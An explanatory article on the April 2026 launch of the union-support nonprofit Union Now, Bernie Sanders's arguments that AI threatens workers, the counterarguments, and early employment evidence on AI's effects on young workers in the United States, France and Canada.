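# The launch of Union Now in April 2026: Bernie Sanders, "worker power" and the threat of AI to jobs

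## What was launched in New York on 12 April 2026, and who launched it?

Union Now is an American nonprofit that raises money for workers who are trying to form a union, have been fired for trying, or are on strike. It opened its public fundraising on Sunday 12 April 2026 with a rally at Terminal 5, a music venue on the West Side of Manhattan. Sara Nelson, the president of a flight attendants' union, conceived the organization and hosted the rally. The best-known speakers were Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City. Most press coverage led with Sanders rather than Nelson, and one headline described the event as the launch of a "Worker Power" movement, which is not the organization's name.

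Sanders twice sought the Democratic presidential nomination and has made the political power of billionaires his main theme. He is also the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Senate committee that handles labor law. In that role he published a report on AI and jobs, which his office announced in *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*. Nelson leads the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, part of the larger Communications Workers of America. She was earlier the union's vice president and a strike chair, according to her official biography, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Sara Nelson* (2022). Mamdani, a democratic socialist, won the mayoralty in 2025 and took office on 1 January 2026.

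### What a union does and how workers form one

A union is a group of workers who act together to improve their pay, benefits and treatment at work. This is roughly how the Economic Policy Institute defines it. The institute is a think tank that runs an information project on unions with the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. The main thing members get from a union is a written contract, called a collective bargaining agreement, whose terms the employer cannot change at will.

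Workers usually start by signing cards to show that they want a particular union to represent them. An employer may accept the cards and recognize the union, but most refuse, and the workers then ask a federal agency to hold an election. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) handles elections at most private companies. The National Mediation Board handles them at airlines, including Delta, which Nelson's union has been trying to organize. NABET-CWA's *Organizing Update* describes a smaller airline case, in which an overwhelming majority of flight attendants at Eastern Airlines signed cards for Nelson's union and then filed for an election with the Mediation Board.

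If the union wins, the agency certifies it as the workers' representative. The employer must then bargain with it in good faith but does not have to agree to a contract, so a union can win its election and still have nothing in writing for years. The first agreement between a union and an employer, called the first contract, came up repeatedly at Terminal 5.

Union Now's backers also often refer to strike funds and union density. A strike fund is money set aside to replace part of workers' pay while they strike. Unions that have one normally build it from members' dues, which is little help to people who have no union yet. Union Now's stated purpose is to raise union density, the share of employed wage and salary workers who belong to a union.

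### The rally at Terminal 5

The event's full title was "Union Now: Building the Labor Movement". Doors opened at noon and speeches began at two, with music by the songwriter Josh Ritter, according to the schedule in Hoodline's *Bernie And Mamdani Bring Union Heat To Midtown Labor Rally* (2026). People signed up for free tickets through Friends of Bernie Sanders, the senator's campaign organization. The venue's promoter and all but one of the reporters place the rally indoors at Terminal 5, a few blocks from the Hudson River. People's World's *Weingarten, AFA’s Nelson, plus Sanders and Mamdani, help launch pro-union non-profit* puts the crowd on a pier on the river, which looks like a mistake.

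Whitney Curry Wimbish, who covered the launch for the magazine *The American Prospect*, found the room loud and cheerful, with union banners around the walls. Nelson hosted the event and used the role to advocate for Delta's workers. She dated the decline of American unions to 1981, when President Ronald Reagan fired the striking air traffic controllers.

Mamdani spoke early in the event and had the crowd repeat his refrain that New York is "a union town". He recalled joining Sanders on picket lines with striking nurses and Starbucks workers, and he promised that his administration would stand alongside the workers Union Now supports. He called increasing union density "the most effective tool" for addressing income inequality. Several reports place the speech on his hundredth day as mayor, but in the official transcript, the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Delivers Remarks With Senator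 Bernie Sanders* (2026), he says he took office 102 days earlier.

The confusion arose because Mamdani gave a separate address on his first hundred days that same evening. City & State (2026) reported that he spoke at the Knockdown Center in Queens, where Sanders appeared as a surprise guest. Democracy Now!'s *Zohran Mamdani Touts Accomplishments After 100 Days as NYC Mayor* (2026) treated both events as rallies marking the milestone. The achievements the mayor listed in Queens, such as new child care centers and faster buses, had nothing to do with Union Now.

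Other union officers also spoke. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, welcomed the new organization partly because many groups of workers her union had recently organized still lacked a first contract. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) also listed Connor Spence of the Amazon Labor Union, Ardist Brown of the service workers' local 32BJ and Sara David-Hess of the Writers Guild of America East among the speakers.

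Workers from Delta, Amazon, Starbucks, the outdoor retailer REI, Whole Foods, Microsoft, Wells Fargo, New York University and other employers filled much of the rest of the program. Some were trying to form a union, while others had won a union election years earlier. Steve Buckley works at REI's SoHo store, which in 2022 became the first in the company to unionize. He told the crowd that he was "standing four years after we first unionized, without a first contract", and he described dismissals of union supporters and mass layoffs during that time. The organizer Jaz Brisack (2026) quotes the speech at length in *What Starbucks Taught Me About Union-Busting*. Brisack, who helped found the Starbucks union, was in the audience and plainly wants Union Now to succeed, but Buckley's account of his own store does not depend on Brisack's support.

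Brittany Norris, a flight attendant on the organizing committee at Delta, said that strikes and public actions cost money and that the effort falls on the workers themselves. Jerome Sloss, who delivers for Amazon and belongs to a Teamsters local, said that when he tries to win over co-workers, "too often the cost of living and exhaustion drowns out my words". A school paraprofessional spoke of trying to live in New York on a low salary. In the passages that reporters quoted, the workers talked about dismissals, delay, low pay and tiredness, but not AI, which the two politicians brought up.

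Sanders spoke last, and his speech went well beyond the new nonprofit. The fullest account is an unsigned news report that the site Ubirata Online reposted. In that account, Sanders compared today's billionaires to nineteenth-century monarchs who believed in their divine right to rule, told Elon Musk "and his friends" to go to hell, and cited Mamdani's election as proof that organized voters can beat very rich opponents. He called for rebuilding the trade unions and made two political demands that a fund for striking workers could do little about: an end to the influence of super PACs, the committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, and a Democratic Party that belongs to the working class.

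### The people behind Union Now

Wimbish calls the organization Nelson's "brainchild" and names the activists who helped her form it:

- Faye Guenther, the president of Local 3000 of the United Food and Commercial Workers
- Richard Bensinger, a former organizing director of the AFL-CIO, who advised the baristas who began the Starbucks campaign
- Jon Hiatt, formerly the AFL-CIO's general counsel and chief of staff
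- Courtney Laudick, a lobbyist for the union National Nurses United
- Evan Sutton, a national organizer of the #TeslaTakedown protests against Musk's car company

Accounts differ on who did the most. Brisack says Nelson and Guenther led the effort together. LRI Online's *Big Labor's New Strike Fund Is Open for Business* (2026), written for employers by a consultancy that advises them on unions, names Nelson, Bensinger and Hiatt as co-founders, but not Guenther. At the time, People's World looked on Union Now's website for a list of its architects and first funders and found none.

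Accounts differ on the role of the journalist Hamilton Nolan. Wimbish includes him among the activists who helped form the group, while LRI Online quotes him as saying that he had "no formal role" and had "been helping informally". The two descriptions may well cover the same work, since a person can help start a group without holding a post in it. His own statement is the better evidence on whether he held one. He was an open supporter, and on 11 April, the day before the rally, he published a post titled "How To Put Money Directly Into Union Power" in his newsletter, *How Things Work*.

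Most of the people on this list are union insiders, and none is an elected official. In *Sanders and Mamdani back launch of nonprofit to support union organizing*, Daly (2026) correctly describes the two politicians as backing a launch that labor leaders ran. The Nation likewise writes in its biography *Sara Nelson* that the group was founded "with support from" them. Sanders claimed no larger role. When Wimbish asked him about people who want a union but fear losing their jobs over it, he answered, "That's what Sara Nelson is attempting to address right now".

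Sanders's campaign organization handled the sign-ups, and Mamdani thanked him from the stage for "bringing us together today". Sanders seems to have drawn a good part of the audience and most of the attention, while Nelson and her colleagues supplied the organization. Nelson described Union Now as a 501(c)(3), the tax-code category for charities. Federal law bars such groups from campaigning for or against candidates, so Union Now could not legally serve as a campaign arm for either man.

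The rally at Terminal 5 was also part of a longer campaign by Sanders, and it resembled the stops on his "Fighting Oligarchy" tour. He began touring the country early in 2025 to speak against what he calls oligarchy, starting in competitive House districts that Republicans held. Fortune (2025) reported that his team had first waited to see whether a prominent Democrat would do this instead. Unions were part of the tour from early on. WHYY's *‘Fighting oligarchy’* (2025) reported that local union leaders joined him at a May Day stop in Philadelphia. That September he brought the tour to Brooklyn College to campaign with Mamdani, according to Democracy Now!'s *Bernie Sanders Campaigns with Zohran Mamdani in NYC* (2025).

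### Where the "Worker Power" label came from

The label "Worker Power" comes from a report of 13 April by Brett Wilkins (2026), *Sanders Leads Launch of ‘Worker Power’ Movement to Fight ‘Status Quo Economics’*, in Common Dreams, a progressive news site funded by reader donations. Wilkins opens by saying that Sanders headlined the launch of a movement that would build up organized labor and "expand worker power across the country". That phrase is part of a longer quotation, which Wilkins does not attribute. The headline capitalizes two words from it and presents Sanders as leading the launch. The body of the report uses the correct name, Union Now, throughout.

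Other sites passed the story on, including the finance and politics blog Naked Capitalism, which reprinted the report by Wilkins (2026) with an editor's note. The editor had searched several news stories and the websites of Sanders and the flight attendants' union but had not found out how the new group would help anyone, and he wondered whether the rally had been a one-off. The question was reasonable given that report, which gave far more space to Sanders's speech than to the fund. Nelson had explained more of the plan to Wimbish, whose article appeared a week later.

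The label has had a second source of confusion since Labor Day in September 2026, when Mamdani signed an executive order creating a Mayor's Office of Worker Power, led by Tony Perlstein, a former longshoreman and auto workers' organizer. The city office has no stated connection with Union Now. Its tasks, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Launches First-in-the-Nation Office of Worker Power* (2026), are to hold hearings, produce research, inform workers of their rights and refer them to organizations that can help; they do not include giving grants to strikers.

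The wording of the Common Dreams story also blurred who had said what. "Status quo economics" is Sanders's phrase: he told the crowd that "status quo politics and status quo economics is no longer good enough" if the middle class is to survive. The warning that "the worst is yet to come" is his as well, and he made it conditional on the country failing to transform its economic and political systems. But the sentence that opens the story, in which Republican policies, "union-busting corporations" and "the imminent threat of artificial intelligence" together press on American workers, belongs to the reporter. Common Dreams (2026) printed it as plain narration, with no speaker attached. ("Union-busting" is critics' word for employers' campaigns to prevent, delay or break a union, some of them lawful and some not.)

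Mamdani made the bluntest statement about AI that afternoon, saying "AI and robots are coming for human jobs" before moving on to the erosion of worker protections. Sanders spent longer on AI. According to a report that Ubirata Online reposted, he supported his warning that the worst was still to come by citing the money that Musk and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos want to put into robots and automated factories.

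## What did Sanders say AI would do to workers?

Sanders argued that AI would let a few very rich people replace much of the American workforce, and that how badly workers fared would depend on who controlled the technology. He made this argument at least three times in five days. He included it in his attack on billionaires at the Terminal 5 rally, and afterwards Jacob Fuller questioned him about it for the *Rolling Stone* article *Can America's Working Class Organize Before AI Crushes It?* On 16 April Fox News published Sanders's op-ed *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, in which he explained his reasons most fully.

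Mamdani's one-line warning about AI and robots was much less specific. In the transcript from the NYC Mayor's Office, he does not say who is behind the change, how many jobs it will take or what might stop it. Sanders could be just as blunt, telling Fox readers there was "a good chance it will take your job", but he usually tied the threat to particular owners and to what the public lets them do. People in the audience shared the worry. One, a member of a carpenters' union, told Fuller that AI would hit like a "freight train" and that neither party had laid out a way forward for workers.

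### From ownership to lost income

Sanders's argument begins with who owns the technology. He told the crowd that Musk had more wealth than the bottom 53% of Americans and that 938 American billionaires had added $1.5 trillion to their fortunes in 2025, according to the report on Ubirata Online. In the op-ed he named Musk, Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Peter Thiel as the people pushing AI and robotics. The broad picture is right, since a small number of founders and executives direct much of this spending. But ownership is spread more widely than control. Sanders noted in a later *New York Times* op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, that public pension funds hold hundreds of billions of dollars in company stock. Some of the profit therefore reaches ordinary savers, who have little say in how companies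 use AI.

Sanders told Fuller that the billionaires' goal was "to throw workers out on the street and reduce labor costs". His best evidence was Bezos's attempt to raise $100 billion to buy factories and automate them, since automation is largely meant to save labor. He also quoted AI companies but stretched their words. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". Sanders presented this as an aim, but Amodei has mostly talked about job loss as a danger. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a survey of the dispute for the Carnegie Endowment, places Amodei among "the alarmed". Sanders also wrote that OpenAI's charter makes it the company's mission to build systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the 2018 charter, those words define artificial general intelligence, and the stated mission is to ensure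 that it benefits all of humanity.

Nobody can settle the investors' motives from outside, and Sanders had been more careful about them six months earlier. In *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires*, an op-ed of October 2025, he asked whether the investors wanted to raise living standards and answered, "Maybe. But I doubt it." His argument does not really depend on their motives, because a manufacturer that only wants to keep up with a cheaper rival has the same reason to replace its staff as one with a greedy owner.

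In the April op-ed, Sanders asked why any business would hire a person if AI and robots could cut its labor costs by 80 to 90%, a figure for which he gave no source. He added that machines take no vacations, need no health care and do not form unions. Tawil lists much the same advantages for employers, but also several things that would slow them down: people must still check work in medicine, law and finance, licensing rules protect some professions, and capable robots are hard to build.

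Sanders said that AI's owners "want to replace workers" and not just specific jobs. A person who loses one job to a machine can usually look for another, but that does not help if the same machine can do the next job too. Most of his argument depends on how far employers will go, which is not yet known.

Sanders asked how people without wages would pay for food and housing if displacement happened on that scale. He also asked what would happen to Social Security and Medicare, which rely on contributions from workers and their employers. A shortfall in those contributions would affect retirees too.

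He explained the loss of political weight less fully. He ended the rally speech by describing a society in which "fewer and fewer people have more and more wealth", democracy weakens and workers find themselves on the street "with no recourse". He told Fuller that the trade union movement was the strongest force for preventing an oligarchy. Bargaining power connects the two, and he had explained it better in a mid-2025 interview, published as Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts*. Employers, he said, would tell workers to accept a pay cut or pay more for health care, because machines could replace them if they refused. He compared this to employers' use of bad trade policies in the 1970s. Such a threat can hold down wages even if nobody is dismissed, so this part of the argument still holds if the forecasts of mass unemployment are wrong.

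### Shorter hours instead of fewer workers

Fuller asked Sanders whether he saw job losses as inevitable. Sanders replied that the struggle was over who benefits, without saying yes or no. He asked whether it would be a bad thing if robots let a worker's week fall from 40 hours to 20 with no loss in pay, and answered, "I don't think so."

Suppose a firm has 100 employees working 40 hours a week, and new machines double what each of them produces in an hour. The firm can make the same amount with 50 people working 40 hours or with all 100 working 20 hours. If weekly pay per person stays the same, the first option halves the wage bill and the second leaves it unchanged. Sanders wants workers to receive the gain as free time, as in the second option. But the firm also has to pay for the machines, so an owner who chose that option would lose money unless sales grew. Under the 32-hour week that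 Sanders has proposed for years, output per hour would need to rise by only 25% to keep output the same.

A shorter work week helps only where people still do part of the job. A driverless truck leaves no hours to share. Driverless vehicles were the first example in Sanders's April op-ed, which described his ride in a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco. If AI can eventually replace labor in general, as he fears, a shorter week would help fewer and fewer people. He seems to have seen this problem, because the same op-ed called for the country to guarantee everyone decent housing, health care and education.

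Sanders was inconsistent about how certain the losses were. On 16 April he said that millions of drivers would probably lose their jobs within a decade "if there is not a counter reaction", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Yet TechRadar quotes him as saying unconditionally that in ten years "the idea of a manufacturing job will no longer exist". The conditional version fits better with everything else he was doing that week, because organizing workers makes little sense if nobody can change the outcome.

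The last step in his argument, that working people ought to get the gains, is a value judgement that evidence about jobs cannot prove or refute. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants faster automation, rejected it in *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025), its reply to a report on AI by Sanders's staff. ITIF wrote that "workers do not deserve protection from automation", only retraining and support if they lose their jobs. It argued that the public also includes children, retirees and business owners, and that policy made for the workers at risk would hold back everyone else's standard of living.

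### How the argument grew from 2025 to Stanford

Sanders had already expressed most of this view in the Gizmodo interview. He called AI "neither good nor bad", asked for a 32-hour week and said that the rewards of fifty years of rising productivity had gone to the people at the top. Beyond jobs, he asked what happens to someone who spends all day talking to a chatbot instead of friends or family. He also said that very knowledgeable people, including one he had spoken to that day, feared that humans would be unable to control the technology.

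In October 2025 he put jobs first. His staff's report warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, and in the op-ed published with it Sanders wrote that work, "whether being a janitor or a brain surgeon", is an essential part of being human. He offered five remedies:

- a 32-hour week with no loss in pay
- worker-elected directors in at least 45% of the board seats at large corporations
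- at least 20% of a company's stock for its workers
- more employee-owned businesses
- a tax on large corporations that replace workers with robots

The list did not include rebuilding the unions, although Sanders had told Gizmodo that unions needed to be militant about AI. Rebuilding them was one of his main demands at the Union Now launch six months later.

Sanders raised other dangers in another op-ed in late 2025, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. He asked about mass surveillance, teenagers who use AI for companionship, and whether leaders would go to war more readily if robots did the fighting. The last danger he raised was that humans could lose control of the planet. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, had told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than people.

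Sanders spoke at Stanford University on 20 February 2026 with Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for part of Silicon Valley, before more than 1,000 people. He urged the audience to keep asking "who is pushing this revolution, who benefits from it, and who gets hurt" (The Stanford Daily, *Sanders, Khanna denounce role of AI in wealth inequality*, 2026). He had met technology executives earlier in the day. Gambino reported in *‘Slow this thing down’* that Sanders said Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the speed and scale of what was coming.

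Much of what Sanders said at Stanford was about the place of work in people's lives rather than wages. "Are we superfluous in the process?" he asked, according to San José Spotlight (2026), and he wondered what people would do with their lives if work stopped being an important part of them. The question bears on his own remedies, because a 20-hour week would keep people in work, while a government payment to people without jobs would replace only their income.

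Khanna shared Sanders's alarm about the power of technology billionaires but would not support a halt to new data centers. He wanted to "steer" AI, and his principles included using it to extend what workers can do and making it easier for companies to hire people than AI agents. Sanders answered that policymakers needed time to catch up. He may be right, but a pause alone does not give workers more control over the technology, which was the point of his argument. Khanna's principles would need a Congress willing to enforce them against the companies.

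By April, Sanders was raising wider worries about AI alongside the economic one. His *Wall Street Journal* op-ed that month, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, covered jobs, friendship, privacy, democracy and the environment, and then the possible extinction of humanity. The Fox op-ed of 16 April was mostly about work and raised loss of control at the end, as "last, but certainly not least". By September 2026 he was putting that fear first, and Common Dreams was reporting on his plan to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities.

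### The case that automation creates work

Most of Sanders's critics accept that AI will take over many tasks but deny that this will leave people without jobs. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told an audience of start-up founders in July 2026 that a job has a purpose made up of many tasks, and that the purpose remains when some of the tasks go. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his favorite example. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet the number of practicing radiologists in the United States grew by about 12% between 2010 and 2022. The example calls for caution, because Huang sells the chips that AI runs on and those years came before most of today's AI systems. Still, it shows how badly a leading expert can misjudge whether workers will be needed once a machine can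 do one of their tasks.

Tawil explains that automation can create new work by making a product cheaper or better. If customers then buy much more of it, the industry may need more people even though each unit takes less labor. If they do not, they have money left over to spend on other things, and jobs grow there. New tools also lead to new products and new kinds of work, and 60% of American jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. One study found that Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23%, though such firms may grow partly at the expense of rivals that did not automate.

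Automation does not necessarily create jobs or raise wages in the industry that automates. When a grocery store replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant, sales do not rise to make up for the lost jobs. Hand-weavers lost both wages and work after mechanized looms spread in the early nineteenth century. ITIF concedes that technology has not directly created more jobs than it eliminated in any decade since 1850. It argues that the savings created jobs elsewhere, for teachers, nurses and insurance agents, and accuses Sanders of the "lump-of-labor fallacy", the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. The Washington Times (2026) recalls that activists warned President Johnson in 1964 that machines were improving faster than people could keep up, but employment then grew for decades.

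Sanders fairly summarized this argument to Gizmodo as "Jobs lost, jobs created, not such a big deal." He replied that AI is not like the Industrial Revolution and could be much more severe. At Stanford he added that the change was coming far faster. Amodei agrees with him on this point. In Tawil's account, Amodei argues that earlier machines improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left clear roles for people, while AI is improving within a few years and threatens junior staff in many fields at once. Extra spending creates jobs for people only if they do the new work better or more cheaply than AI does. The historical record cannot settle whether they will, because no earlier machine could do so many different kinds of work, but Sanders's reply becomes stronger the faster AI improves.

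In the April op-ed, he also replied that workers had heard the promise before. In the 1990s, he wrote, corporate America told them that free trade would create millions of jobs and raise wages, and companies then closed thousands of factories and moved production abroad. This only partly answers the economists. It is a good reason to doubt that gains for the whole economy will reach the people harmed along the way, and Tawil agrees that American governments have failed to protect or retrain workers whose jobs went to robots or foreign factories. But it gives no reason to think that AI will create too few jobs.

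The two sides also disagree about who has gained from past technology. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), from Sanders' office, includes a chart in which productivity has risen by 150% since 1973 and corporate profits by more than 370%, while the average worker's real weekly wage has fallen by nearly $30. ITIF fairly objects that the chart compares total profits with average wages. But ITIF prefers to use the growth of total wages, which rises with the number of workers and so cannot show how a typical worker has done. ITIF also argues that competition forces companies to pass their savings on in lower prices or higher wages. That argument is weaker if a handful of companies come to dominate AI, as Sanders expects.

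Economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs. The *Wall Street Journal* surveyed 16 leading economists in June 2026, and according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), half expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. A month later, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives signed a statement that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Fortune reported that they named both "large-scale job displacement" and "major gains in living standards" as possible results. Sanders's forecast is therefore a serious possibility, but he often presents it as likely, and he relies heavily on predictions by AI executives, some of whom have since softened theirs. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Amodei has walked back his warning about entry-level office jobs and that Altman no longer expects a "jobs apocalypse".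 On the left, a writer for the LPE Project has criticized Sanders for repeating the industry's hype.

The economists closest to the unions agree with Sanders about worker power but doubt his forecast. In a May 2026 webinar, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute described their alarm about AI as "pretty low". They argued that technology affects how fast the economy grows, but that policy and institutions mostly determine who benefits from the growth, and that American workers were in a weak position before AI arrived. If they were wrong and AI did make human labor much less valuable, they said, its owners would collect the gains and the country would have to redistribute ownership. Sanders reached the same conclusion in his *New York Times* op-ed, where he proposed that the largest AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund.

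## Is AI already taking workers' jobs?

AI has probably made it harder for young people to find a first job in some kinds of office work, but as of mid-2026 it had not caused widespread job losses in the United States. The harm so far is narrower than the "imminent threat" in the Common Dreams story. It has also affected different workers from those Sanders warned about in April 2026, when he forecast the end of factory and warehouse work and the loss of millions of driving jobs. His most alarming figure, nearly 100 million jobs lost in ten years, comes from a chatbot's predictions.

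### How Sanders's staff arrived at nearly 100 million jobs

The figure comes from the October 2025 report by Sanders's committee staff, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders published with a short account of the method. The staff began with O*NET, a federal database of the tasks people do in each occupation, which had detailed lists for 774 occupations and 15,638 tasks in all. They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, classify every task by whether machines would be able, within ten years, to do none of it, do it with a person involved, do part of it, or do all of it. "Machines" included robots and other automated equipment as well as chatbots.

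The staff combined these ratings into one score per occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. For example, an occupation with one core task that machines could do completely and one supplemental task that they could not do at all would score two-thirds rather than one-half. The staff converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up the results. The total was 97 million jobs, well over half of all jobs in the country.

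The percentage for heavy-truck drivers was 47%. The staff multiplied it by a workforce of roughly 2.2 million and got 1,031,940 lost jobs.

The share of a job's tasks that machines can do does not determine the share of workers they would replace. Besides driving, truck drivers inspect their vehicles, secure loads and keep records. If software took over only the records, every truck would still need a driver. If it took over the driving, many trucks could travel with nobody on board, even though people at the depot would still have to do the other tasks. A score of 47% could therefore mean almost no job losses or very heavy ones, depending on which tasks the machines can do. The staff did not explain how they got from the share of tasks to the share of workers.

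The ratings are also unreliable. GPT-4.1 could not determine what a robot would cost in 2035 or whether regulators would allow it. It estimated job losses of 40% for home health aides but only 25% for personal care aides, whose work is very similar. For each of these jobs, the staff's table implies a workforce of about 3.9 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a single figure of about that size for the two jobs together, so the staff seem to have counted the same people twice. Correcting this would lower the total by only about a million, but the error suggests that nobody checked the numbers very closely.

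The total also leaves out any jobs that automation might create, so it is not a forecast of how many people will be out of work. The exercise does give a rough idea of which occupations involve a lot of work that machines might take over, with fast food, customer service and warehouse jobs near the top. The staff were fairly open about its limits, writing that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and describing the result as one possible future in which corporations push ahead aggressively. The report's title omits these caveats and says that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million jobs in a decade.

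### What AI exposure measures

Sanders's staff adapted their method from research by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who used similar ratings to estimate how much of the work in each occupation a language model could do or speed up. Economists call this an occupation's AI exposure, and it does not measure job loss. An accountant who can do the same work in half the time has a highly exposed job, whether the firm dismisses half its accountants or takes on twice as many clients.

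Employment records are needed to find out which of these happened, because exposure ratings only sort occupations into groups. According to a Brookings review of the research, several teams have matched the ratings with recent employment data to see whether exposed occupations are doing worse than others.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known study of this kind uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou's exposure ratings and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

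| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | about −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |

The study's main figure is a 19% gap between the number of young people in exposed jobs and the number there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as less exposed ones. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026, compared with the 110 there would have been with the faster growth. Slightly more than half of the gap comes from the fall in exposed jobs and the rest from growth in less exposed ones, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The same calculation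 with data to July 2025 gave 15%, so the gap is widening.

Employers were hiring fewer young people into occupations exposed to AI. The rate at which young workers left or lost jobs in those occupations also fell after 2022, at least as much as in the least exposed occupations. Base pay hardly adjusted, so the change was in the number of jobs rather than in wages.

Several details suggest that AI is a cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude models, which separate requests that hand a task over to the AI from those in which a person works with it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but was flat or rising where they mostly worked with the AI. Older workers gained most from the second kind of use. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar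 effects on the hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

When the first version of the study came out in August 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates instead, according to Fortune (2026). Rates had risen sharply in 2022, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. The updated study makes this explanation much weaker. Young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates does not change that gap. The gap also kept growing long after rates peaked. Adjusting for remote work narrows it only to 15 points.

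Education is harder to account for. When the economists adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation who have a college degree, the difference fell by half, to 9 points, and was no longer statistically significant. Jobs exposed to AI often require a degree, so the payroll data fit two explanations. Employers may have cut back on new graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may hurt graduates in particular because it can already do much of what they learned in college.

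There are other reasons for caution. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT existed, especially during the pandemic. The ADP customers in the sample are larger than average, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. The economists present their results as early warning signs, not as proof that AI caused the decline. AI most likely caused part of it, though how much is unknown. Neither interest rates nor remote work would explain why the decline is concentrated among the young and in jobs where people hand work over to AI.

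### France and Canada

French data show much the same pattern. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published on 8 October 2026, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI could most easily do or assist the work. Fewer permanent contracts were ending as well. Employment was not clearly different at firms that reported using AI heavily.

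The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Among its results, Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28% drop in junior hiring in office occupations. These figures measure hiring rather than employment, so a young person who takes a temporary contract or stays longer with an employer is missing from the count of permanent hires but still has work.

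The main exception is Canada, where a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

In another paper from the same agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Mehdi and Frenette found that employment had generally grown between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They warned that recent trends might reflect AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change, trade tensions with the United States, or some mixture of these.

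The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment has risen since 2019 in occupations highly exposed to AI relative to others, mainly because unemployed people have more trouble finding a new job in them. Workers in those occupations have not been leaving or losing their jobs noticeably more often than other workers. The rise began well before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of it.

### Layoffs that companies connect with AI

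If AI has mostly reduced hiring, the layoffs that dominate the news are a poor measure of its effects. The October 2025 report by Sanders's staff relied heavily on such layoffs. A table in the report compares companies' enthusiasm for AI with their job cuts, profits and executive pay. Amazon had laid off 27,000 people and Meta 21,000 since 2022, and Walmart had cut 70,000 jobs in five years.

The table does not show that AI caused these cuts, and AI clearly did not cause some of them. Meta announced the first 11,000 of its layoffs in early November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. The five-year period for Walmart also began before language models were of much use to a retailer. Technology companies had hired quickly during the pandemic, and many would have cut staff afterwards anyway.

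Executives also have reason to credit AI for layoffs, because investors would rather hear that new technology has reduced the need for staff than that the company hired too many people or that sales are weak. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because firms still made only modest use of it. The first layoffs that AI could explain were mostly in finance and information technology, and DG Trésor noted that companies sometimes blamed AI for layoffs they had made for other reasons.

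The more useful evidence in the staff report is what companies told investors about their plans. JPMorgan Chase expected its operations headcount to fall by about 10% over five years while the business grew by more than 25%. That is about 2% a year, a reduction a large bank can usually make by not replacing people who leave. If the plan succeeds, thousands of jobs will disappear without showing up in layoff counts.

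### Why total employment has held up

Hiring can fall sharply well before total employment changes much. Suppose a company has 100 employees and ten leave each year. If AI lets it manage with 97 the following year, it will hire seven people instead of ten. It has dismissed nobody and is only 3% smaller, but it has cut its hiring by 30%. If its sales are growing, it may not shrink at all.

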